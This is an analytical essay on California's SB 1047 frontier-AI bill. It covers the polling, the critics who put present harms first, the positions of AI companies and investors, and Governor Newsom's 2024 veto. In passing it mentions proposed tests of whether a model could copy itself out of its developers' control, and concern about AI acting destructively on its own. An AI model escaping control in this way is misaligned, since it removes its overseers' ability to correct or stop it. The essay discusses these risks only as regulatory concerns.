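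The highest support figures came from the bill's sponsors. In a May survey commissioned by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, David Binder Research found that 77 per cent of likely California voters supported the bill, rising to 82 per cent after they were told its main provisions. It also found that 66 per cent distrusted technology companies to focus adequately on safety, while 25 per cent trusted them. In September, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80 per cent of voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign it.

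The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation to prevent AI catastrophes, ran several polls in California. In its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), AIPI reported 59 per cent support for the bill and 20 per cent opposition in July. AIPI also reported that 64 per cent of voters who worked in the technology industry supported the bill. The American Prospect lists two more AIPI results, 65 per cent support in early August and 70 per cent later that month.

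The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the one poll that found more opposition than support. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports 28 per cent support and 46 per cent opposition. Rosenblatt ran it within weeks of the AIPI polls, and the wording explains the difference in results much better than any change of opinion.

| Poll | Sample | What respondents read about the bill | Result |
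|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | California voters | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, then arguments from both sides, including that supporters were "fear mongering" | 59% for, 20% against |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | A new state agency, large fines on small start-ups, and companies leaving the state | 28% for, 46% against |
| YouGov, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Tests before release, and reasonable safeguards if a model could shut down the power grid or help to create biological weapons | 80% for signing |
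| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, then arguments from both sides | 62% for, 25% against |

Rosenblatt's respondents read that the law would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", but nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or safety tests. Fines could have been that large, but only for companies that had spent more than $100 million on training a model, and only for breaking duties set out in the bill. The reference to a new agency had some basis, because the bill still contained the Frontier Model Division at the time of the interviews. Just before this question, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. Wiener told The American Prospect that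 the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Chamber spokeswoman replied that the wording came directly from the bill.

By contrast, the wording of the question in YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) encouraged support for the bill. Respondents read a list of disasters and a statement that companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards" against them, a requirement few people would oppose.

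The most useful poll is the last, because AIPI wrote its questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the bill led by 37 points after a short summary of each side's case. The lead was 26 points when voters chose between fuller sets of arguments, including the argument that laws should deal with current harms first, and 15 points when they read which well-known people and groups stood on each side. The bill led in every version, but a real campaign would have resembled the later questions more than the first, so the 37-point lead may overstate how firm the support was.

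Wording also explains the polls' disagreement over who should regulate. Rosenblatt's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51 per cent to 25. In the joint poll, 47 per cent thought California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34 per cent would leave regulation to the federal government alone. The joint poll's question included the possibility that Congress might do nothing, which was the main reason for a state bill.

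A Pew Research Center poll that neither side paid for points in the same direction as most of the others, though it did not ask about SB 1047. It found that 67 per cent of Americans familiar with chatbots worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far, according to KQED. None of the polls supports the sponsors' final release, which listed "77% of California voters" as members of the coalition behind the bill. Most of those voters had probably learned what the bill did from the person asking the question.

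### Critics who put present harms first

The register lists two groups under "support if amended", Oakland Privacy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. On 26 March, EFF (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee about an early draft, arguing that a focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". It also found key terms vague. The draft counted a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model as a reportable incident without defining "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". EFF thought such an unclear law would favor the companies with the most money to spend on compliance. It also objected to criminal penalties for developers who had wrongly judged a model safe, and to requiring computing providers to keep records on their customers.

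EFF's other argument came from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that safety is not a property of a model. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a harmful link or attachment. A model that writes the email has no access to what is behind the link, so it can be made to refuse phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. If they are right, safety training inside the companies can achieve only so much, as critics of alignment also believe. EFF used the argument to oppose a legal duty on developers. It is strong for phishing but weaker for a model that gives someone detailed help with a biological weapon, because the answer itself is dangerous.

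EFF wanted the bill amended to cover only CalCompute. That would have removed every safety duty, so EFF, nominally a supporter, in effect opposed nearly everything the Center for AI Safety wanted. The legislature later addressed some of EFF's complaints. It dropped the exemption developers could claim by judging their own models safe, the perjury penalty, and the phrase "sustained sequence", but it kept the record-keeping requirement for computing providers.

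Others agreed about priorities but opposed the bill. Mozilla (2024) described the harms it covered as "as of now theoretical", and in late August Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to pursue alternatives that would "address concrete AI risks". In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) objected that the bill put speculative dangers ahead of demonstrable misuse, though they liked CalCompute and the whistleblower rules. The American Prospect calculated that three of the Democrats who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received about $4.2 million over their careers from technology companies, AI investors and their employees. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where such donors are also constituents, so the donations are weaker evidence of industry influence than they appear.

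Industry groups used the same argument. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, Todd O'Boyle compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* and urged lawmakers to deal with "real-life bad actors and harms". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which Chamber of Progress also signed, accepted that Wiener had amended the bill in good faith but argued that it was still basically flawed because it "regulates model development instead of misuse". The letter favored moving responsibility from the developer to the user. EFF and the trade groups both wanted lawmakers to deal with present harms, but their aims were quite different, since EFF feared that the bill would strengthen the largest companies, many of which the trade groups represented.

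Some people who care about present harms backed the bill anyway. Axios reports that a group of academics including Lessig admitted that SB 1047 did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward". The actors' union had fought studios the year before over the use of AI to imitate performers, and it supported SB 1047 even though the bill did nothing about that. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that made outside audits mandatory in June, also wrote a bill against algorithmic discrimination in the same session, so she evidently saw no need to choose between the two issues. Her bill did not pass in 2024, which could support Alex Hanna's view that SB 1047 drew lawmakers away from discrimination, but business groups had their own reasons to fight it.

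The coalition widened in 2025. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, as supporters. Neither is in the June 2024 register. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

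## What the AI companies and investors asked for

For most of the 2024 session, the largest AI companies let trade associations argue against SB 1047 for them. According to *Big Tech and the little guy*, they began writing to Sacramento in their own names in June, when the bill had passed the Senate and was moving through the Assembly with little resistance. The August amendments addressed the objections that applied only to the June and July drafts, but other objections would have applied to any version.

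### Google, Meta and the trade associations

Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the governor's office that the bill would hold back innovation without doing much about known risks. Google also warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*.

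Meta's June letter was more specific. Rob Sherman wrote that the company shared Wiener's goals but that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He said no benchmarks existed for the safety tests it required, and companies and governments were still deciding which to use, the Washington Examiner reported. This was a good argument against the June draft, which required developers to give reasonable assurance about their models. It was weaker against the August text, because a sensible developer can run tests before an official benchmark exists. The amendments did less to weaken Sherman's other main objection, which was about open-weight models.

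LAist found little about the whistleblower rules in the long letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment on the rules. OpenAI pointed to an in-house remedy, its own policy, which it said protected employees' right to raise issues with government agencies. The companies may have had no objection to the rules, or they may have thought it unwise to object in public a few weeks after the reports about OpenAI's exit agreements.

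The trade associations wrote more often and changed their position less. On 26 March the coalition led by CalChamber (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. On 23 August, a week after the amendments, it called the bill "fundamentally flawed" in a *Floor Alert* to Assembly members (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024) and said no amount of clarification could fix it. It credited the amendments with addressing perjury and the timing of training, but little else.

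Several of the coalition's remaining complaints do not match the bill. It compared SB 1047 to a law that makes engine designers guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous car around their engine and holds them automatically liable if somebody does. The bill asked for reasonable care, not a guarantee. The coalition also complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but phishing would have counted only if it caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

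The coalition raised one hard question, which was whether a developer could ever reasonably go ahead if it could never completely rule out that a stranger would misuse its model. The bill allowed this because it prohibited only unreasonable risks, but nobody could say in advance how much risk a court would accept. The coalition also argued that a rule based on computing power and cost would miss dangerous models that were cheap to train. A legislature could fix this gap by covering more models, but the coalition did not want that either.

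Before the Assembly voted, two other business groups asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the national business lobby accepted that government had a role in regulating AI but called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. According to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), the signatories of a second letter included the Bay Area Council, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and two research groups that favor light regulation, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom.

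### Investors and start-ups

The start-up incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The founders claimed that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this false. The claim came from the bill's perjury clause, which applied only to knowing lies. LAist reports that Wiener spoke to founders at Y Combinator in July and said he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that by then he was comparing the dispute to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks, the street gangs in *West Side Story*.

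Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case from investors in a letter of 2 August. The firm managed more than $35 billion and held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. He counted at least three existing models above 3×10^25 operations and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. But 3×10^25 was the threshold for fine-tunes, and none of the three models was known to have reached the higher threshold for new models. He also argued that the $100 million threshold meant little because many start-ups had raised more than that to pay for training, but few of them would have spent it all on computing for a single model.

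Ramaswamy had a better argument about compliance costs. Large software companies have plenty of lawyers, but start-ups have to hire expensive outside counsel, who would advise them to list every conceivable risk in the certification that the July draft required. He cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much. The August amendments removed the threat of perjury, which was the strongest reason to list so many risks, but the fear of a lawsuit remained.

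The firm also raised constitutional objections. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, a state law may not burden interstate trade far more than it benefits the state's residents. Ramaswamy called the bill's burdens tremendous and its benefits to California "essentially nil", because federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. Those laws punish attackers but do not require AI companies to take precautions against such misuse of their models.

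He also pointed out that nothing in the bill limited it to developers that did business in California, and concluded that companies could escape it by leaving the state. Wiener said the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state. The bill's text does not settle the question, but courts would probably have applied it at least to models offered to Californians. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. Ramaswamy cited that case because several justices had endorsed weighing a state law's burdens against its benefits. A company that wanted Californian customers would probably have gained little by moving its head office.

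### OpenAI and the argument for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after the amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", especially the aim of developing and releasing AI safely, but opposed the bill because he thought the federal government should regulate frontier models.

Kwon argued mainly that the federal government had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which he treated as matters of national security. That expertise was in the defense and intelligence agencies, the standards institute NIST and the new US AI Safety Institute, and he wrote that states competing for the few available specialists would spread it more thinly. He added that Washington had signed international agreements on AI safety, and that decisions about open and closed models involved export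 controls and investment rules, which are federal matters. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China.

The argument about expertise is reasonable. California's attorney general does not employ bioweapons specialists, and the August amendments had removed the state office that might have hired some. But the bill already deferred to federal authority in several places. Its enrolled text said that the act did not apply to the extent that federal law overrode it, and that the state's guidance and audit rules had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the AI Safety Institute. The bill could therefore have added to a patchwork of state laws only until Congress legislated on the subject.

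Kwon had little evidence that Congress would act. He listed three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. One would have established the AI Safety Institute in law, another would have given researchers more access to computing, and the third was about education. None would have placed safety duties on OpenAI. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but the Republican platform promised to repeal it, which Wiener gave as a reason for California to act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

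The argument that companies would leave California had some support in the state's congressional delegation, and Kwon quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that they might incorporate elsewhere. Lofgren said in her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that she rarely wrote to the state legislature but had not expected the bill to move so quickly. She was the senior Democrat on that committee, which has jurisdiction over AI, so the dispute was partly about whether Congress or the state legislature would write the rules. Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024).

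Kwon thought states should pass laws on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and help to build data centers and power plants. OpenAI was thus recommending rules on present harms to a state that was about to regulate catastrophe. Critics who suspect the companies' motives would expect the opposite, that companies would use talk of catastrophe to hold off rules on present harms. OpenAI's recommendation doesn't show that it would have supported a strong law on hiring bias, but it does suggest that a company's arguments depend on the bill it faces.

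Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the matter but doubted it would. He added that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, according to the fuller text in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. He also cited the support of retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and former assistant secretary of defense Andrew Weber.

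Wiener was nearly right about the letter. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but only as examples of what he thought a state should not be handling. He did not claim that any required test was impossible, any deadline too short or any penalty too high. He did object to state enforcement, which was one of the bill's provisions. Wiener went too far when he said that OpenAI appeared to acknowledge that the core requirements, including the ability to shut a model down, were reasonable and workable. Kwon never mentioned shutdown, so the letter does not show that he agreed with that requirement.

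### Altman's testimony and Musk's support

OpenAI had sounded different a year earlier, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. When a senator asked what rules he would write, he proposed a new agency that would license the development of models above a certain capability level and could revoke licenses. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself out of its makers' control.

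SB 1047 was milder than Altman's proposal in the most important respect, since no official would have had to approve a model. It did require independent audits, and Kwon did not object to them. Altman was speaking to Congress about a national agency, so OpenAI could say it had always wanted federal rules. But the federal measures Kwon praised in 2024 were much weaker than Altman's proposals, and he did not ask Congress for licensing in his letter. Either OpenAI's view of regulation had changed, or it found strong regulation easier to support when no legislature was about to pass it.

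By contrast, Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, wrote on his social network X on 26 August that SB 1047 was a tough call, but that California should probably pass it. He said he had favored AI regulation for more than 20 years. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed supporting a bill the company opposed. But xAI was building one of the largest computing clusters in the world and would very likely have had to obey the law too.

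### Anthropic's July letter

Anthropic is the most useful company for judging the complaint about alignment, because its leaders feared the same disasters as the bill's sponsors and the bill would have regulated it. In its letter of 23 July to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic wrote that it took seriously both large-scale misuse and AI that acts destructively on its own. It thought such harms were likely in the near future and did not believe private companies had adequate incentives to prevent them. But Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, wrote that Anthropic could not support the bill in its current form.

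Dempsey wanted to cut the bill down to what he called its "safety core", which would require companies to publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, and give them a reason to make it work. He blamed most of the opposition on provisions outside that core. If a company's protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had set it off.

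Anthropic promised to support the bill if lawmakers accepted all of its amendments, and said it might or might not if they accepted only some. The table compares its requests with the bill's enrolled text.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome | What the enrolled text did |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Granted | Contained no such rule |
| Remove perjury | Granted | Required a signed statement without penalty of perjury |
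| Count the quality of a company's protocol when judging reasonable care | Granted | Made it one of four factors |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the company has finished its own tests | Granted | Exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the pre-release duties |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly | Limited fines on developers to cases of harm or imminent danger, but let the state seek court orders over any breach |
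| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly | Abolished it, but gave several of its powers to the Government Operations Agency |
| Let the agency raise the thresholds for covered models, but not lower them | Partly | Let it move the operation counts either way, with a fixed $100 million minimum |
| Treat a fine-tune as a new model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly | Adopted the $10 million minimum and an operation count, without the 10 percent test |
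| Have companies publish redacted protocols instead of filing documents with the Division | Partly | Required publication, but also copies and yearly statements for the attorney general |
| Expect less exact and repeatable tests | Partly | Required records detailed enough to repeat a test, "as and when reasonably possible" |
| Replace orders to delete a model with "full securing", which means deleting all but a few closely guarded copies | Partly | Named neither remedy, but let courts grant any appropriate relief |
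| Remove whistleblower duties that mention contractors | Partly | Did not require contractors to run reporting channels, but barred them from silencing or punishing employees |
| Leave the contents of the protocol to the company | Refused | Kept the list of required contents |
| Remove identity checks by computing providers | Refused | Kept them |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements about a protocol or failures to follow it | Refused | Also protected reports of any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
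| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Refused | Kept 72 hours |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US objectives from critical harms, and drop the catch-all category | Refused | Kept the category and added no such exclusion, though it made an exception for conflicts with federal contracts |

Four requests succeeded, eight succeeded in part and five failed. The limit on fines mattered far more than the wording about outside testers. The 10 percent test would have mattered most for the most expensive models. Under Anthropic's version, someone could have spent up to $30 million fine-tuning a model that cost $300 million to train before the result counted as a new model.

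The legislature limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that published no protocol, ignored its own or lied about it, even before any harm occurred. Dempsey did not specify which penalties he meant, so the two versions are hard to compare exactly, but a company that refused to write a protocol would have risked less under the final bill than under a plausible version of Anthropic's proposal.

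### Anthropic's August letter

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the amended bill as halfway between the original and what the company had proposed. He judged it "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain of this. He set out arguments on both sides and did not ask Newsom to sign, though supporters counted the letter as an endorsement.

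Amodei thought the bill's main benefit was that companies would have to adopt protocols and be honest about them. Some developers still had no such policy, others had been vague, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. He described the details of the protocols as "up to" the companies, which understates how much the bill required them to include. He also expected developers to invest in the science of preventing disasters, and not only in more capable models, because a protocol's quality would affect a company's liability.

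Amodei's main remaining worry was that the Government Operations Agency's binding rules for auditors might let it influence developers it could not instruct directly. He thought this probably would not happen but found the wording ambiguous. He also disliked the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before any harm occurred. He concluded that the burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers sensibly.

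Amodei and Kwon disagreed most clearly about Congress. Amodei accepted that, in theory, the federal government might handle these risks best, since they involve national security. But he expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years, and he worried that Congress would not act in time. He suggested that California could use the federal institute's guidance instead of waiting for a federal law.

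Amodei also wrote that the bill's proponents had underestimated, until very late, the danger that people would associate rules against catastrophe with burdensome or illogical regulation. He called this one of the worst things that could happen to the field.

### Enforcement before or after a catastrophe

Anthropic based its case against prescribed rules on its own experience. Amodei and other leaders had spent months writing the Responsible Scaling Policy, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The policy was less than a year old, and no company had written one before. Anthropic argued that state officials might well choose the wrong precautions, and that companies would then spend their effort complying with them. It called safety protocols "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

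Under Anthropic's alternative, which it called deterrence, developers could be liable after a catastrophe. That would give them, as the people who know their models best, a financial reason to find out what works. They would publish their protocols so that others could learn from them, and best practice would emerge over time. A company that thought the danger imaginary could do little about it, but could be liable if it was wrong. Deterrence would still be a strict approach if courts could enforce it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told LAist that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what frightened the companies.

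One objection to relying on lawsuits is that they come too late. Courts can make a company pay for a wrecked power grid, but they cannot undo mass deaths. Companies also learn most from liability when accidents are common and fairly small. Carmakers learned a great deal from lawsuits because there were many crashes, but an AI developer might go years without an accident and then have a catastrophic one. Under Anthropic's plan, published protocols and incident reports could provide earlier lessons, but they would show what had gone wrong only if companies noticed and reported it.

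Another objection is that the company might not be able to pay the damages it owes. Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion, and its model could cause a $100 billion disaster. A $50 million safeguard would reduce the chance of that disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $1 billion to society. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so the safeguard is worth only $20 million to its shareholders, and they are better off without it. Larger damages awards would not help, because the company could not pay them.

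A company as rich as Google is more likely to be able to pay damages than a young developer that has spent its investors' money on computing. The bill's clause on affiliated companies would not have helped against a firm that was too small to pay. Mandatory insurance might help, because an insurer would have its own reason to inspect the safeguards. Amodei's August letter listed regulation of insurance as one way to strengthen companies' incentives, alongside liability and private regulators. SB 1047 did not require insurance, and few insurers would promise to cover a $100 billion loss.

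Uncertainty about the right precautions makes rules riskier to write, but it also weakens the alternative that Anthropic preferred, because it makes carelessness harder to prove. Under Anthropic's proposal, a court would ask whether a company's protocol had fallen short of best practice. If nobody yet knew what best practice was, the company could say that its plan had been as good as anyone's. After a disaster, investigators would know much more about what had gone wrong, but courts in negligence cases judge people by what they could have known beforehand.

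Amodei did not want to rely on liability forever. He thought prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in as little as two to three years. But he expected serious misuse in as little as one to three years, so it might have come before those rules. That could justify either writing imperfect rules early or Anthropic's preference for a flexible law that a state could tighten later.

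People who had seen a company ignore its own procedures were less patient. Daniel Kokotajlo told LAist that with a lot of money, power and reputation at stake, he did not think a company "should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". His example was the release in India that he and Saunders also raised in their letter. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly. No one was hurt, so the bill's liability for catastrophes would not have applied. Its main duties probably would not have applied either, because the model was almost certainly too small. An employee could have used the whistleblower rules if the model had posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that would have been hard to show.

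Wiener argued for binding rules by telling legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in one year or five, or what profit pressures they would face. His argument did not depend on anyone's past conduct.

### Commercial interest and honest doubt

The companies had commercial reasons to resist SB 1047, which would have cost them money, exposed them to lawsuits and let outsiders see their safety work. Anthropic had commercial interests too. It already had a safety policy, so a law requiring one would have cost it less than it cost rivals without one. It asked lawmakers to drop identity checks at computing providers, which included two of its largest investors, Amazon and Google. A shorter whistleblower section and a longer deadline for incident reports would have made compliance easier for Anthropic itself.

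There were also honest reasons to doubt the bill. Meta was right that the tests lacked agreed benchmarks, and Anthropic had found even its own rules hard to apply. Open-source groups and EFF, which had no frontier models to sell, also found parts of the bill vague or unworkable. Someone can sincerely believe that defense agencies should handle bioweapon risk even if their employer would benefit from it.

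A company's response to the amendments offers some evidence of its motives. Anthropic set out what it wanted, received about half of it and moved from refusing support to cautious approval. A company with real objections to the text would behave this way, but so might one bargaining for a less demanding law. The California Chamber of Commerce treated the August changes as minor and repeated complaints that no longer applied to the text, such as the one about an emergency kill switch. No amendment by a state legislature could have met OpenAI's objection. The objection might have been a matter of principle, but with Congress inactive, accepting it would have left the companies with few binding duties.

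Anthropic's proposal is the company position closest to what critics of alignment predict, because its leaders feared dangerous AI and wanted the companies to choose the remedy. The Future of Life Institute, which had the same fear but no product to sell, had asked for independent audits, and Saunders and Kokotajlo wanted the state to be able to hold companies to their commitments. These positions differ more because of who would have had to obey the law than because of how much anyone feared AI. Even Anthropic accepted legal liability and a published plan, and Amodei told Newsom that some legal framework for frontier AI was critical, whether or not SB 1047 became law.

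## The veto and its stated reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. A California governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned, but cannot rewrite it. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that AI could cause a catastrophe and that California should act before one happened. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate and to the evidence behind it. He did not specifically criticize the audits, the whistleblower rules, the shutdown requirement or the attorney general's powers, although trade groups had attacked several of these for months.

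### Size and cost as a measure of danger

Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing needed to develop a model or on "the system's actual risks". He warned that smaller, specialized models might become as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so.

Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, because two models trained with 10^26 operations can differ greatly if one developer has better data or methods. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren that he supported using it anyway because he thought the largest models had the greatest potential for both benefit and harm, and because the $100 million threshold excluded start-ups.

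Compute also has practical advantages as a threshold. Several of the bill's duties began before training, when a developer can estimate compute but cannot yet test the model. Computing providers can count operations, so an outsider could check the developer's figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10^26 operations as the threshold for its reporting rule.

Newsom treated compute and actual risk as alternatives, but SB 1047 used both. It used compute to determine which developers had to run tests, and the tests to assess the risk. A law based on risk alone would need another way to find the risky models, perhaps by making every developer run tests. That would burden the small companies that the bill's opponents said they wanted to protect.

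Cheaper training would have weakened the bill's threshold over time. Suppose that a model with some worrying ability takes 2×10^26 operations to train in 2024 and costs $200 million, or $100 million per 10^26 operations. If better methods halve the number of operations needed each year, a developer in 2026 can train an equally capable model with 5×10^25 operations for $50 million, even if the price of computing stays the same. The bill would have required the Government Operations Agency to keep the operation threshold in line with the scientific literature and make sure it covered models that posed significant risk, but the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum. Even if it had lowered the operation threshold to 10^25, the bill would not have covered the 2026 model, because training it cost too little.

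Developers also improve models after the main training run by training them further on reasoning problems, connecting them to tools or giving them more computing time for each answer. On 12 September, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that tends to do better when it works on a problem for longer. The bill's final text accounted for such gains in covered models by requiring developers' tests to assess the risks of later modification. But a model below the threshold would have stayed below it no matter how many tools its developer added.

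The bill was less clear about further training on a smaller model. If a developer used 8×10^25 operations for the main run and 4×10^25 afterwards, the total would have passed 10^26, but the bill did not specify whether to add the two figures. Its definition of fine-tuning applied only to models that were already covered. A small model trained to imitate a covered model's answers would probably also have fallen outside the bill, since it was not a copy and so not a derivative.

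Compute is still useful as an early warning. The most expensive models usually acquire a new ability first, so a state can test them to learn what cheaper models may do a year or two later. But SB 1047 would not have required the developers of those cheaper models to act on the warning.

Newsom was right that the bill would miss some dangerous models, but that is a reason to cover more of them. Restoring the March draft's clause on smaller models with similar performance, or letting the agency change the dollar minimum, would have addressed much of his objection.

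Newsom also feared that covering only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security". He offered no evidence that people would relax, and the same worry applies to the narrower AI laws he had just signed, none of which dealt with every danger. SB 1047 would have left small models unregulated, and the veto left both small and large models unregulated.

### Where a system is used

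Acting on Newsom's next complaint would have led to a narrower law. He wrote that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. NetChoice and its allies had similarly asked him for rules on misuse instead of model development.

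Governor Newsom was right that some of the bill's duties applied regardless of how a model was used. The developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor and file a yearly statement whether its customers used the model to run a power station or to plan meals. But these duties applied to the model as a whole, not to each function, so adding a meal planner would have cost the developer little. A company that rented the model for its meal-planning app would have had no duties at all. Other duties varied with the danger: the developer's cybersecurity had to be appropriate to the model's risks, and a developer whose tests found nothing alarming would have needed few safeguards.

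A rule based on where a system is used works well for software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but badly for a general-purpose model, because people can ask for help making a pathogen in the same chat window they would use to ask for a recipe. A government can also regulate both uses and developers. The European Union's AI Act, which had come into force that August, grades systems by their use and puts separate duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

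Newsom complained that the bill was too strict about harmless uses of large models. The limited duty exemption, for large models whose developers could rule out danger, would have answered part of this complaint, but the Assembly committee had deleted it three months earlier, partly to meet a business objection.

### The demand for an empirical basis

Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but presumably meant measuring what models can do and how fast they are improving. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and to state agencies' work under his executive order to study AI threats to critical infrastructure.

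Lofgren had made a similar argument. In her letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or dangerous weapons resulting from advanced models. In reply, Wiener cited press reports about experts who had tested models for their usefulness in making biological weapons, one of whom said the tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named such weapons as a potential threat from their own models, and that a legislature waiting for completely clear standards would never act.

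Lofgren wanted evidence of harm, while Wiener offered evidence that AI was becoming more capable, much of it expert opinion reported in newspapers. Evidence of capability is the only kind available for a catastrophe that has not happened. Newsom said he did not want to wait for a catastrophe, so he was very unlikely to be asking for proof of harm. If he wanted better measurements, SB 1047 would have supplied some through its test records, audits and incident reports.

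Newsom's criticism is stronger when applied to the bill's numbers. Wiener could give reasons for concentrating on the largest models, but not for thinking serious danger began at $100 million. Newsom cited no study for his own claim about smaller models, though he said only that they "may" become as dangerous.

He also wrote that any framework must keep pace with the technology. The agency's yearly updates could have kept much of SB 1047 current, but not the dollar minimum or the list of critical harms.

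### What Newsom conceded

Newsom wrote that he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He said that safety protocols must be adopted, that the state should put guardrails in place beforehand, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". "Bad actors" could mean careless developers, whom SB 1047 would have punished, or criminals who misuse models, whom the trade groups wanted the state to pursue instead.

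Newsom disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. OpenAI had based its opposition to the bill on the opposite view, so Newsom gave the company the veto it wanted but rejected its main argument.

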